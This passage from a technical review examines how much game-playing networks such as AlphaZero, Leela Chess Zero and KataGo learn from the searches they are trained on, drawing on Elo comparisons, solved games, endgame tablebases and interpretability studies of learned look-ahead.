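| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The search used 300 simulations per move early in training and 600 at the end. Interpolating between the rows for 100 and 1,000 simulations puts a 600-simulation search at about 2,820 Elo, 1,160 above the network. Most of the total gap of 1,593 points therefore comes from the first 600 simulations, the amount of search the network was training to copy by the end. The 1,160-point estimate is approximate because each rating has a margin of about 50 points, and a second Stockfish setting gave estimates that differed by up to 128 points. Searches with the finished network are also stronger than the earlier searches that supplied much of its training data.

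Even a perfect copy of a 600-simulation search would not match a deeper search. In a separate test with a fixed network, Braun found that searches with 600 and 10,000 simulations chose the same move in only 72.4% of positions.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings for two other self-play chess programs, AlphaZero and the open-source Leela Chess Zero, with and without search. It also reports how many of 10,000 chess puzzles they solved, where solving a puzzle means finding the full known winning sequence. The table gives Elo ratings, with the share of puzzles solved in brackets.

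| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 (56.1%) | 1,992 (82.0%) | 2,470 (95.6%) |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 (88.6%) | 2,418 (95.9%) | 2,858 (99.6%) |

In the middle column, the program evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move that leads to the best one. This rule beat the policy network in both programs. The shared network had therefore learned things about chess that its policy output did not fully use, so a rating for the policy alone understates what training passed on.

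The puzzle results show that the network loses more strength in some positions than in others. Leela's policy network failed 11.4% of the puzzles, about 28 times as many as the full program, which failed 0.4%. Puzzles tend to use positions where the right move depends on an exact sequence of replies, which is also where search can help most.

### Replacing search with more training

The gap between network and search also depends on how much training the network has had. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this in Hex by training about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saving 2,800 snapshots along the way. Every network trained with search trees of 64 positions. Jones then rated snapshots on the 9×9 board with trees of 1 to 512 positions. A tree of one position has no lookahead, so the player relies on the network alone.

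With ten times as much training computation, a program could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search. If this rate held over the whole range, a network without lookahead could match a player with a 512-position tree after about 200 times as much training, since log 512 / log 15 is about 2.3 and 10^2.3 is about 200. Training happens once, while search is repeated at every move, so the extra training can be worthwhile if the program plays enough games.

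Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that a search has to improve the move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all the positions in its data.

Jones's strongest programs played on a par with MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. When perfect play is achievable, a network's deficit can disappear, and the same rate of exchange may not apply to chess or Go. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) did find a similar relation between training computation and strength in two other small board games, Connect Four and Pentago.

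Braun trained smaller "student" networks to test whether more search could make up for a poor copy. One student, with 1.33 million parameters, learned to reproduce a larger teacher's move probabilities and game predictions. It was 176 Elo weaker than the teacher when each used 25 simulations, and 258 Elo weaker when each used 250. Extra search added more strength by building on the teacher's better predictions than by correcting the student's errors.

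A later student had about 470,000 parameters and trained on stored search results. It trailed the final program by 417 Elo at 10,000 simulations and 378 at 100,000, but the change in the gap is too small to distinguish from measurement error. A longer search did not remove the loss from copying in either experiment. When amplification and distillation are repeated, a worse copy can therefore make the next round's slow process worse, even if that process has plenty of time to compute.

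### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues also trained chess networks by distillation alone, without self-play. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a conventional search-based chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This produced 15.3 billion training examples. Their largest network, a transformer with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates and played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

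The network's tournament rating was 2,299, compared with 2,711 for the version of Stockfish that it copied. This 412-point deficit corresponds to an expected score of about 9% against Stockfish. The network solved 95.4% of the puzzles and Stockfish 99.8%. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so memorisation cannot explain the network's success. Increasing the network from 9 million to 136 million parameters raised its rating by 234 points, but doubling it to 270 million added only 40. Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether a still larger network would close the gap.

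Their tests of different loss functions on a smaller network also support the Hex result. With a standard classification loss, the network chose Stockfish's best move in 61.9% of positions and solved 80.6% of the puzzles. With squared error, it chose the best move in only 58.9% of positions but solved 80.8% of the puzzles.

One of the network's weaknesses came from its training target. Stockfish reports the number of moves to a forced checkmate, but Ruoss and colleagues converted all of these results to a 100% chance of winning, so mate in three and mate in five had the same value. The network could switch between winning plans from move to move and end up drawing or even losing. When it played on Lichess, they therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves if both the network and Stockfish rated all five as almost certain wins. The network's Lichess ratings thus include a little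 help from search.

Braun's program also had trouble finishing won games at one stage, for a different reason. Braun had excluded many late positions from training, so that noisy positions from very long games would not dominate the data, and had shortened the searches there. This left 27–32% of games unfinished at the move limit. Estimates from short searches replaced the missing results in up to 38% of the new training data, which made the network worse at finishing games and left even more of them unfinished. The program recovered its ability to finish games after Braun restored full searches for late positions, though several other settings changed at about the same time.

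Later work narrowed some of the gaps between searchless networks and programs that search. *Stop Regressing* (2024) repeated the distillation from Stockfish with a loss that spreads each target over neighbouring values. This closed the gap on puzzles with AlphaZero using 400 simulations, which is easier to match than Stockfish. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) used 54.3 billion Stockfish evaluations for chess, more than three times as many as Ruoss and colleagues used, and still added search to its language models.

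The developers of Leela Chess Zero cared more about playing strength than about copying a particular search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a transformer they designed specifically for chess, and Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that versions of it similar in size to their own networks play better with less computation. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) studies how networks that copy Stockfish handle unfamiliar positions, using one trained with the newer Stockfish 17.

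### Learning without targets from search

A network can become strong without learning from a search. Boige and colleagues compared AlphaZero with approximate value iteration, which uses a network with no policy output. The program looks one move ahead and chooses the position with the best estimated value. It never builds a search tree, though it makes random moves 30% of the time during training on the smaller games.

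Boige and colleagues matched this player against AlphaZero with 512 simulations per move, scoring a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. It averaged −0.09 ± 0.04 in Connect Four and 0.38 ± 0.09 in 7×7 Hex. Hex has no draws, so it won about 69% of those games. The player needed at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex.

They also put its values into AlphaZero's search while keeping AlphaZero's policy network. The combined program made fewer errors against a perfect opponent at every search budget they tried. A policy network that copied AlphaZero's original search perfectly would therefore have repeated mistakes that better values could prevent.

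The simple player did less well in larger games. In Othello and 9×9 Go, it was weaker than MiniZero, a published implementation of AlphaZero, when MiniZero ran 200 simulations per move. But MiniZero became stronger when its search used the simple player's values. That search still relied on MiniZero's own policy network, which had learned from search, so the experiment shows only that good *values* can be learned without search in these games.

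An older comparison supports using search to train policies. Anthony and colleagues started from the same Hex network and trained it with either expert iteration or REINFORCE, which adjusts a policy according to game results without search. Expert iteration learned faster and produced stronger policies, averaged over five runs. Whether search targets are worth the computation they require therefore depends on the alternative training method. Neither Boige and colleagues nor Anthony and colleagues tested full-size chess or Go.

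### What an Elo gap measures

An Elo rating summarises results against a particular group of opponents. On Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues' largest network was rated 2,895 against humans but only 2,299 against other programs. They suggest three reasons. Humans tend to resign lost games, so the network doesn't have to finish them. Humans and programs rarely play each other, so their rating scales may differ. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably than people do.

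Gaps in different games are hard to compare, because longer games offer more chances for errors. Suppose that a network plays like its search except on 2% of its moves, where it makes an error that the search always punishes with a win. If the players are otherwise evenly matched, the network's expected score is

½ × 0.98^T

where T is the number of moves it makes in a game. With 40 moves per game, it scores 22% and trails by about 217 Elo. With 100 moves, it scores 7% and trails by about 459. The network copies the search equally well in both cases. AlphaGo Zero's gap of 2,130 points in Go therefore doesn't mean that it copied its search three times as badly as AlphaZero, with its gap of 693, did in chess.

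A rating also barely reflects rare errors that a deliberate opponent could exploit. Suppose a network matches its search except in one kind of position, which arises once in 1,000 ordinary games and which the network always loses. Its score against an equal opponent falls from 50% to 49.95%, a loss of about 0.35 Elo. Detecting that difference with reasonable confidence would take about 4 million games, assuming no draws, whereas each of Braun's final matches had 100.

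## Controlled tests of what the network learns from the search

A program's rating does not show which moves were mistakes, or whether a good move came from the network or from the search during play. In games and endgames small enough for a computer to solve, researchers can check every move against perfect play. They can also change the search during training, remove the change afterwards, and measure what effect remains in the program's play.

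### Connect Four and Chomp

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained small AlphaZero-style programs on two solved games, Connect Four and Chomp. In Connect Four, players drop discs into an upright grid of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four of their own wins. Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. On each turn, a player chooses a square and removes it together with every square below it, to its right, or both. Whoever takes the top-left square loses.

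An existing solver gives the exact score of every Connect Four move. For Chomp, Kong and colleagues calculated each position's Grundy number, the smallest non-negative whole number that isn't the Grundy number of any position reachable in one move. The player to move is losing exactly when this number is 0, so a correct move from a winning position leaves the opponent in a position whose number is 0.

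The Chomp programs trained on 7,000 self-play games with 800 simulations per move, and the Connect Four programs on 14,000 games. Kong and colleagues then collected 60 complete self-play games per setting from three training runs and scored every move that had a correct answer. They also tested the programs on 34 to 56 positions reached by random moves. The rows marked "with solver labels" give results for a modified training method described below.

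| Game and training | Best moves in full games | Games without a mistake | Best moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9×10, standard | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 50.0% |
| Chomp 9×10, with solver labels | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 100% |
| Chomp 10×11, standard | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 40.0% |
| Chomp 10×11, with solver labels | 100% | 60 of 60 | 82.9% |
| Connect Four, standard | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 58.9% |
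| Connect Four, with solver labels | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 76.8% |

In Chomp, the standard programs got the first move wrong in every game. Their play became reliable only near the end, when few squares remained and there was little left to search. Kong and colleagues did not score the networks without search, so the results show which errors remained after the search but not how many it corrected.

The Connect Four figures make the program look worse than it was, because the solver counts a move as a mistake if it wins more slowly or loses more quickly than necessary, even when the result doesn't change. Even so, the program's first mistake came, on average, at about the second move of the game.

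The standard program makes no mistakes in its recorded games on square Chomp boards. Its moves follow a simple winning strategy for square boards. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then answers every move in one with the same move in the other. The program's success on square boards therefore required knowledge of very few positions. The strategy fails on a 9×10 board because the row and column would be unequal.

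To find out whether the training signal was at fault, Kong and colleagues added a third term to the loss,

−Σ q(a) ln p(a)

where q spreads almost all of its probability over the moves that the solver considers best. The network, the search and the value targets stayed the same. On the 10×11 board this raised the share of correct moves in full games from 47.4% to 100%. The network could therefore represent correct play on these positions, and standard training had failed to teach it. Showing the network the last three positions instead of one did not help.

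Even the program that played 60 perfect games chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 random positions on the same board. Solver labels helped much less in Connect Four, where they delayed the first mistake by about four moves but produced no perfect games.

Self-play can also produce wrong value labels. In the standard Connect Four program's games, the player to move won from 117 of 814 positions that the solver scored as lost, because the opponent failed to exploit an earlier mistake. Kong and colleagues conclude that weak training signals are a plausible cause of the failures, but they did not vary the amount of search or the size of the network to rule out other causes.

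### Nim and the difference between winning and knowing the game

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, had already found a sharper failure in Nim. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Players can find the correct move with a short calculation. They write the heap sizes in binary and count how many have a 1 in each place. If every count is even, the player to move is losing. Otherwise, a winning move makes every count even.

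The smallest starting board tested has heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, or 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001 in binary. The counts of 1s in each column, from left to right, are 1, 2, 2 and 5. The only winning first move is to take the whole heap of nine, which changes the counts to 0, 2, 2 and 4, all even. Neural networks have difficulty learning whether a count is odd or even, because changing any one digit reverses the answer.

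Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on three boards and measured how often its value network, without search, correctly identified the winner:

| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Value network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% |

On seven heaps, the value network did no better than guessing, and the policy network chose correct moves barely more often than a random policy. Yet both training losses fell, which means the network matched its training targets more closely, and the program's rating against its own earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds of training.

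Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds a best move in every legal position. One of their examples is a Nim board with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap, because the players then take the other 100 one at a time and the first player gets the last. A program that has memorised this opening move is a champion. To play well in other positions from the same game, it would need to know whether the number of remaining heaps is odd or even, which it had little need to learn in training.

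They also examined Leela Chess Zero in a few chosen positions. In one that imitates a small game of Nim, the policy network assigned a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. The value network evaluated the winning move correctly, so the search found it after a few simulations. In another position, the policy network assigned a higher probability to the wrong move than to a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in two, and the search found the mate after 15 simulations.

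In a position from a game against Stockfish, by contrast, Leela had a forced checkmate in five moves, but its search missed it even after more than a million simulations. The policy network ranked the correct first move second, with a probability of 16.5%, and the value network rated it about the same as the preferred move, so neither estimate steered the search strongly toward the winning line. Zhou and Riis note that the more exhaustive search in conventional chess engines would typically find such a mate almost at once.

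### Chess endgames with and without search

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) measured how many errors search repairs. They tested Leela on every non-trivial chess position with three or four pieces, including the kings, using tablebases that list the correct result of each move. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

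They compared two networks from the same series, an early one after 60 updates from random play and a much stronger later one. Over the six types of four-piece endgame, with about 20.6 million positions in total, the numbers of mistakes add up to:

| Network | Policy network alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 2,061,880 | 171,936 |
| Strong | 47,581 | 714 |

The strong policy network erred in 0.23% of positions, and a 400-simulation search reduced this to 0.0035%. Even without search, the strong network made fewer mistakes than the early network did with search. Training therefore improved the early network more than a short search did, as in the Hex runs where apprentices overtook their former experts.

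Search corrected every policy mistake in positions where checkmate was only a few moves away. The remaining errors were all in positions where the decisive line was long. The policy network's error rate tended to be higher at depths with few positions. A shortage of training examples could explain this, but Haque and colleagues did not count how often such positions occurred in Leela's training games.

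Individual positions show why search succeeds or fails. In one queen endgame, the policy network gave a drawing move a slightly higher probability than the winning move (0.107 versus 0.097). The value network rated the winning move much higher (0.348 versus 0.007), and the search corrected the error after a few simulations.

In another position, both networks rated the same wrong king move highest. The search also chose that move at every budget in the main experiment. It found a winning move only after about 12,000 simulations, when it had reached positions that the value network evaluated more accurately.

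Search can also introduce an error. In a pawn endgame, the policy network gave its highest probability to the winning move, 0.356 against 0.348 for a drawing move. The value network preferred the drawing move, and the search chose it with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations. The search chose the winning move consistently only from about 2,700 simulations. The policy network's disagreement with the shorter searches is a failure of imitation, even though its move is better. Training it to copy one of those searches in this position would teach it a worse move than the one it already favored.

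### Errors that good play hides

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, looked for value errors in games that AlphaZero already played optimally. In tic-tac-toe they could check every legal position. The squared difference between the value estimate and the correct result was above 3, out of a maximum of 4, in about 4% of positions, which means the network was confidently predicting the wrong winner in those positions.

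The errors were largest in positions that rarely or never appeared in training. In some of them, the policy output chose a winning move while the value output predicted a loss. AlphaZero's loss function does not require the two outputs to agree. When Grupen and colleagues started training games from random legal positions, the large value errors almost disappeared. So the network had enough capacity to evaluate these positions, but normal self-play had not given it enough examples of them.

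Not every Connect Four position could be checked, so a trained program was steered into unfamiliar ones. It played itself 100,000 times, and on each turn it had to take the move its search rated lowest. This produced more than 50,000 endgame positions where the value estimate was seriously wrong. Ordinary games against good opponents would reach few of them.

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports related experiments in which AlphaZero played much worse without search, even after it had reached optimal play with search. However, the program without search sampled its moves from the policy's probabilities. A network that gave the best move a 90% probability would still choose another move one time in ten, so part of the drop may come from sampling.

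### Removing a tactical aid after training

Comparisons with perfect play measure how good the network's moves are, but they can't identify which moves it learned from a particular feature of the search. In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this by adding a rule-based tactical module to the search and later removing it. They used 9×9 Gomoku, in which players try to place five stones in a row, and full 19×19 Go.

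The module recognises immediate threats and the moves that answer them. In Gomoku these include completing or blocking five in a row. In Go they are capturing a group that has one liberty left, and rescuing such a group. The module acts only at the root of the search, where it works in one of two ways:

- Soft guidance multiplies a move's prior probability by e^b, where b depends on the importance of the threat, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Every legal move remains available.
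- Forced guidance allows the search to consider only the urgent moves, when there are any. Otherwise it works like soft guidance.

In Gomoku, a move that blocks five in a row has b = 2.4, which multiplies its prior by about 11. If the network gives the block a probability of 0.02 and no other move has tactical importance, soft guidance raises that probability to about 0.18.

The network never receives the module's output as an input, so the module can affect it only by changing the search results and positions that the network trains on. If a program defends better after Li and colleagues remove the module, the improvement must therefore have come from the training data.

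Each program was trained in three versions, with no guidance, soft guidance or forced guidance. The single main measure, fixed before the final test, was the share of positions requiring a defence in which the program plays a correct one. The final test set was opened once. The table combines three training runs per version, and "module on" means forced guidance.

| Game and training | Module off | Module on |
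|---|---|---|
| Gomoku, no guidance | 13.8% | 100% |
| Gomoku, soft guidance | 26.5% | not tested |
| Gomoku, forced guidance | 26.3% | 100% |
| Go, no guidance | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Go, soft guidance | 31.6% | not tested |
| Go, forced guidance | 33.8% | 99.6% |

The network learned to defend better from forced guidance during training. With the module off, its defence improved by 12.6 percentage points in Gomoku and 33.2 in Go. Turning the module back on added another 73.7 and 65.8 points, which came from the search at play time. The network learned about as much from soft guidance, so it didn't need to train on searches that excluded all other moves.

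Measuring what the network learned requires testing the guided program with the module off. A conventional comparison would test the unguided program with the module off against the guided program with it on. In Gomoku that difference is 86.2 points, nearly seven times the learned gain. The module alone also gives the unguided program 86.2 points, so subtracting its gain would give a learned gain of zero. This subtracts too much, because the guided program already finds some of the defences and the module adds less to it.

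Several controls support the claim that training caused the gain. Within each run, all three versions started from identical parameters, and on a separate set of 271 Gomoku positions they initially differed by at most three correct answers. A counter confirmed that the module was never called during tests when it was switched off. Separate code without access to the module computed the correct defences from the rules of the game. Li and colleagues also kept related positions, including rotations and reflections, from appearing in both the development and test sets.

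With the module off, the program still used an ordinary search of 32 simulations to choose its moves. In a separate measurement of the policy network alone, forced guidance raised the total probability on correct tactical moves in Go from 0.3% to 24.0%, so the policy had clearly learned to propose them. In Gomoku the probability rose only from 2.5% to 3.4%. Li and colleagues think that guidance changed the order of moves that were already plausible, and that the short search amplified the difference. Better value estimates could also have helped, since the search uses them too.

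The learned behaviour did not extend far beyond familiar patterns. In one Gomoku run, the program trained with forced guidance found 47 of 271 defences in new examples of familiar patterns, while the unguided program found none. On 1,500 positions with unfamiliar shapes, the guided program found 67 and the unguided one 48, so the gap shrank from 17.3 percentage points to 1.3. With the module on, the guided program answered 1,461 of those unfamiliar positions correctly, so someone who tested only the full program would have concluded that it had learned a general rule.

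The Go programs were also very weak. Each trained on about 1,300 games, compared with 4.9 million in AlphaGo Zero's first run, and longer training might transfer more to the network. Li and colleagues report no confidence intervals because three training runs are too few to estimate the variation between them. The module is a fixed rule, so its effects may differ from those of ordinary lookahead. The experiment does not separate the effect of training on altered search targets from the effect of training on the different positions that guided games reach.

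### From small games to Go

Results from solved games don't transfer directly to Go. Zhou and Riis argue that Nim is unusually hard for a network because hiding even a small part of the board can remove all information about who is winning. In Go and chess, a partial view usually gives some indication of who is winning. A network can therefore learn useful approximations in Go, even though it learns almost nothing in seven-heap Nim.

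The programs in these tests also had much less training than the best Go programs. Leela's endgame results show that further training can remove most of a network's errors. Kong and colleagues caution against assuming their findings hold beyond Connect Four and Chomp.

Small games may make search look more dependable than it is in Go. A search in a short endgame often reaches the end of the game, where the rules determine the result. On a full Go board, the search usually has to rely on the value network's estimates, so errors in them can more easily go uncorrected.

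Move choices in some Go endgames can be checked against exact solutions. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, tested KataGo on 22 composed puzzles that divide the board into small independent areas, which an exact solver can solve separately and then combine. White wins every puzzle by half a point with perfect play. KataGo's strong policy network alone chose a correct move in 58.2% of the puzzles, and a search of 100 visits raised this to 73.6%.

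The success rate of the strong network with search rose and then fell as Husna and Müller increased the search limit towards 102,400 visits. In one puzzle, KataGo never found the only winning move, even with more than 200,000 visits, and rated White's chances below 40% whichever move it considered. In a modified version of another puzzle, it found a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one in a longer search. Its estimates for the winning and losing moves were too similar to tell them apart.

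These puzzles are difficult by design, and a half-point error would not matter in most games. KataGo did much better on easier endgames. In one larger set, it preserved the win in 90.8% of matches against the solver. But the puzzles show that a superhuman Go program's network and search can make the same errors, as Leela's do in chess. They don't show how often an opponent could cause such errors in a normal game, which later attacks on KataGo tested.

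## What researchers find inside networks trained on search

Two networks can choose the same move for different reasons. One might work through the moves that follow, while the other recognises a familiar arrangement of pieces. Researchers can't tell the two apart by their moves until a position comes up where the familiar arrangement is misleading, so they also study the numbers a network computes between receiving a position and choosing a move.

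AlphaZero's training targets contain none of the continuations that the search explored, so a network that looks ahead must have developed its own way of doing so. The network also does a fixed amount of computation for each position, because it runs through its layers once, whereas a search can continue for as long as time allows.

### Probes and interventions

Each layer of a network computes numbers, called activations, from the activations of the layer before it. The last layer's activations determine the move probabilities.

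A linear probe tests whether a layer's activations contain a particular piece of information in an easily readable form. For example, to test whether a layer represents that a player can capture the opponent's queen, researchers record the layer's activations in many positions and label each position yes or no. They then fit a weighted sum of the activations to those labels. If it predicts the right labels for new positions, the layer contains the information, or something closely correlated with it.

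A probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. Interventions test this by changing activations while the network runs. Ablation sets some of them to zero. Activation patching replaces them with activations from another position, as follows:

1. Run the network on the original position and on a slightly altered copy in which the original best move no longer works.
2. Run the original position again, but at one place in the network insert the activations from the altered copy.
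3. Measure how much the probability of the original best move falls.

A large fall means the choice depended on information carried at this place. The studies below measure the fall in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. A fall of 1.5 lowers a move's probability from 50% to 18%.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes to track what a network learned over a million training steps. Using positions from 100,000 recorded games, they fitted a separate probe for each chess concept at every layer and at many points in training. The concepts included parts of Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as king safety and mobility, and 116 custom features, such as forks and pins.

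The researchers scored most probes by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. For Stockfish's overall evaluation, r² was very low at first and began to rise substantially after 16,000 training steps. By 64,000 steps, it exceeded 0.75 after the tenth of the network's 20 layers. Scores for many other concepts started to rise around step 32,000, when the network's preferred opening moves were also changing quickly. A second training run gave similar results.

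One concept was whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. The probe's accuracy rose from layer to layer. Detecting such a threat requires working out the result of an opponent's move, so McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself looks at least one move ahead instead of leaving this to the search.

The probes' errors also suggest that AlphaZero's activations already take captures in progress into account. Among the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's evaluation were 12 positions that the probe rated better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore such a capture because its search will play it out.

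A probe with a high score may be detecting a different feature that usually accompanies the concept. Testing it on new positions from similar games doesn't help, because the two features will usually occur together there too. A low score is also ambiguous. McGrath and colleagues' probes could use only a small share of each layer's 16,384 activations, so they could miss information spread across many of them. For some concepts, including threats, accuracy peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply, so a probe of the last layer alone would have missed them.

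Probes also find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), by Lisa Schut and colleagues, instead starts from AlphaZero's activations and extracts concepts that nobody has named. Schut and colleagues checked that another AI program could learn each concept, and compared AlphaZero's games with human games to check that the concept was new to people. Four of the world's top grandmasters improved at solving puzzles made from these concepts after studying AlphaZero's solutions.

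Four players are too few to measure the size of the effect. The explanations also included parts of AlphaZero's search tree, so the players' improvement doesn't show how much of the knowledge was in the network alone. The study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, does show that some of what AlphaZero learned went beyond familiar human concepts. Probing only for human concepts would therefore be an incomplete check of what a network has copied.

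### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested for look-ahead over a longer sequence of moves. They studied a Leela policy network trained by supervised learning on searches run with an earlier network, which makes it a clear case of distillation. The network is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and it keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could patch one square at a time.

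They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that met three conditions:

- A much smaller network gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The smaller network gave the opponent's first reply at least 50%.

The first condition removes puzzles that simple rules of thumb can solve, and the last keeps the opponent's reply predictable. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third move, counting each player's turn as one.

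Jenner and colleagues made the altered copies by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving another piece. They chose changes that reduced Leela's probability for the original move to less than 10% but hardly affected the smaller network. Patching therefore targeted whatever Leela had learned about these positions that the smaller network had not.

In the middle layers, the square where the third move would land had an unusually large influence. Patching that square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, patching the most influential other square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%.

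Jenner and colleagues also traced how this information reaches the first move through attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between squares. One head in layer 12, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. Setting this connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

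Finally, they trained a probe to predict the third move's destination, given the network's activations and the first move's destination. With activations from after layer 12, it was right in 92% of puzzles. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random parameters, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself. The puzzles were all ones that Leela solves and that have one clear best line. Accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary positions, where several continuations may be reasonable.

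*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Patching the fifth move's destination affected the first move in most types of puzzle. A probe for the seventh move had low accuracy, but still higher than for a random network, so the seventh move seems to be near the limit of what the network represents.

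Jenner and colleagues had followed only one line of play in each puzzle, whereas a search compares several. Cruz therefore selected 609 puzzles that had two good lines, and Leela gave each line a probability of about one half. Patching the destination square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. The network thus appears to compare the later consequences of alternative moves.

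### Calculation or pattern recognition

Elaborate pattern recognition could produce some of the same results. Suppose the network has learned a template for sacrificing a knight to open a line for a rook. The template would include the rook's destination, so patching that square would disrupt it, and a probe could read the third move from it. Choosing puzzles that a small network fails makes simple templates a less likely explanation, but a large network could have learned complicated ones.

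Another of Jenner and colleagues' experiments is harder to explain with templates. Many of Leela's attention heads connect squares that a particular type of piece can move between. When the third move was a rook move, for example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the rook's destination square, but left the move visible. This hid what the rook could do after it arrived. The intervention reduced the log odds of the first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

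On the other hand, the mechanism is specialised. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were generally weaker when the reply landed elsewhere. Cruz found that L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, and another head, L12H17, when it doesn't. When the first three moves all land on different squares, patching any single head has little effect. A general procedure for looking ahead would not need to treat these cases so differently.

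The evidence best fits a mixture of calculation and pattern matching. L12H12 responds to the same arrangement of destinations whether it occurs in moves one to three or moves three to five, which suggests a reusable step of calculation. But the network seems to apply such steps mainly in certain kinds of positions. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests testing the network on positions outside its training data or on chess with slightly changed rules.

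Either way, the network has learned more than a table of answers, but these experiments don't show that it has copied MCTS. None of them tested for anything like visit counts or averaged values, and Jenner and colleagues don't fully explain the network's algorithm.

### Solutions that the network finds and then drops

A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines how Leela's preferred move changes from layer to layer. It uses a version of the logit lens, which feeds an intermediate layer's activations directly into the part of the network that produces move probabilities, skipping the layers in between.

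Playing strength rose with almost every layer. In the tournament in the first version of Sandmann and colleagues' paper, the network was rated 1,121 Elo after layer 11 and 2,264 after layer 14, so the last three layers added about half of its final rating. The move ranking developed less smoothly. Until about layer 12, it had little in common with the final ranking. In some puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", an intermediate layer ranked the solution first but the final layer ranked another move first.

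An intermediate layer might rank the solution first without having calculated that it works, because earlier layers tend to rank aggressive moves highly and puzzle solutions are often aggressive. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on forgotten puzzles. The third move's destination again had an outsized influence, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the second-to-last layer ranked the solution first, cutting the single connection in L12H12 removed the solution from first place 29.9% of the time. In at least these cases, that layer's correct choice depended on information about a future move.

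The 79% result also shows that a probe can mislead if it is the only test, because the probe detects the winning continuation in puzzles where the network plays a different move.

Sandmann and colleagues think that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, check or sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaces it with a quiet move. To test this, they changed the activations in layer 13 by adding a fixed vector chosen to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's moves. The network then solved 92.4% of the 10,000 puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues used, up from 88.6%. The same change recovered the solutions to 71.7% of a separate set of forgotten puzzles.

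Aggressive moves work more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so a general push towards aggressive play could explain part of this gain. The change also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had solved before. The experiment shows that the network's cautious play contributes to the failures, but not exactly how the last layer produces them.

Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every puzzle with the settings of the original training run to find out whether it would have made the same mistakes. This gave the target that training would have used for each position.

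| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
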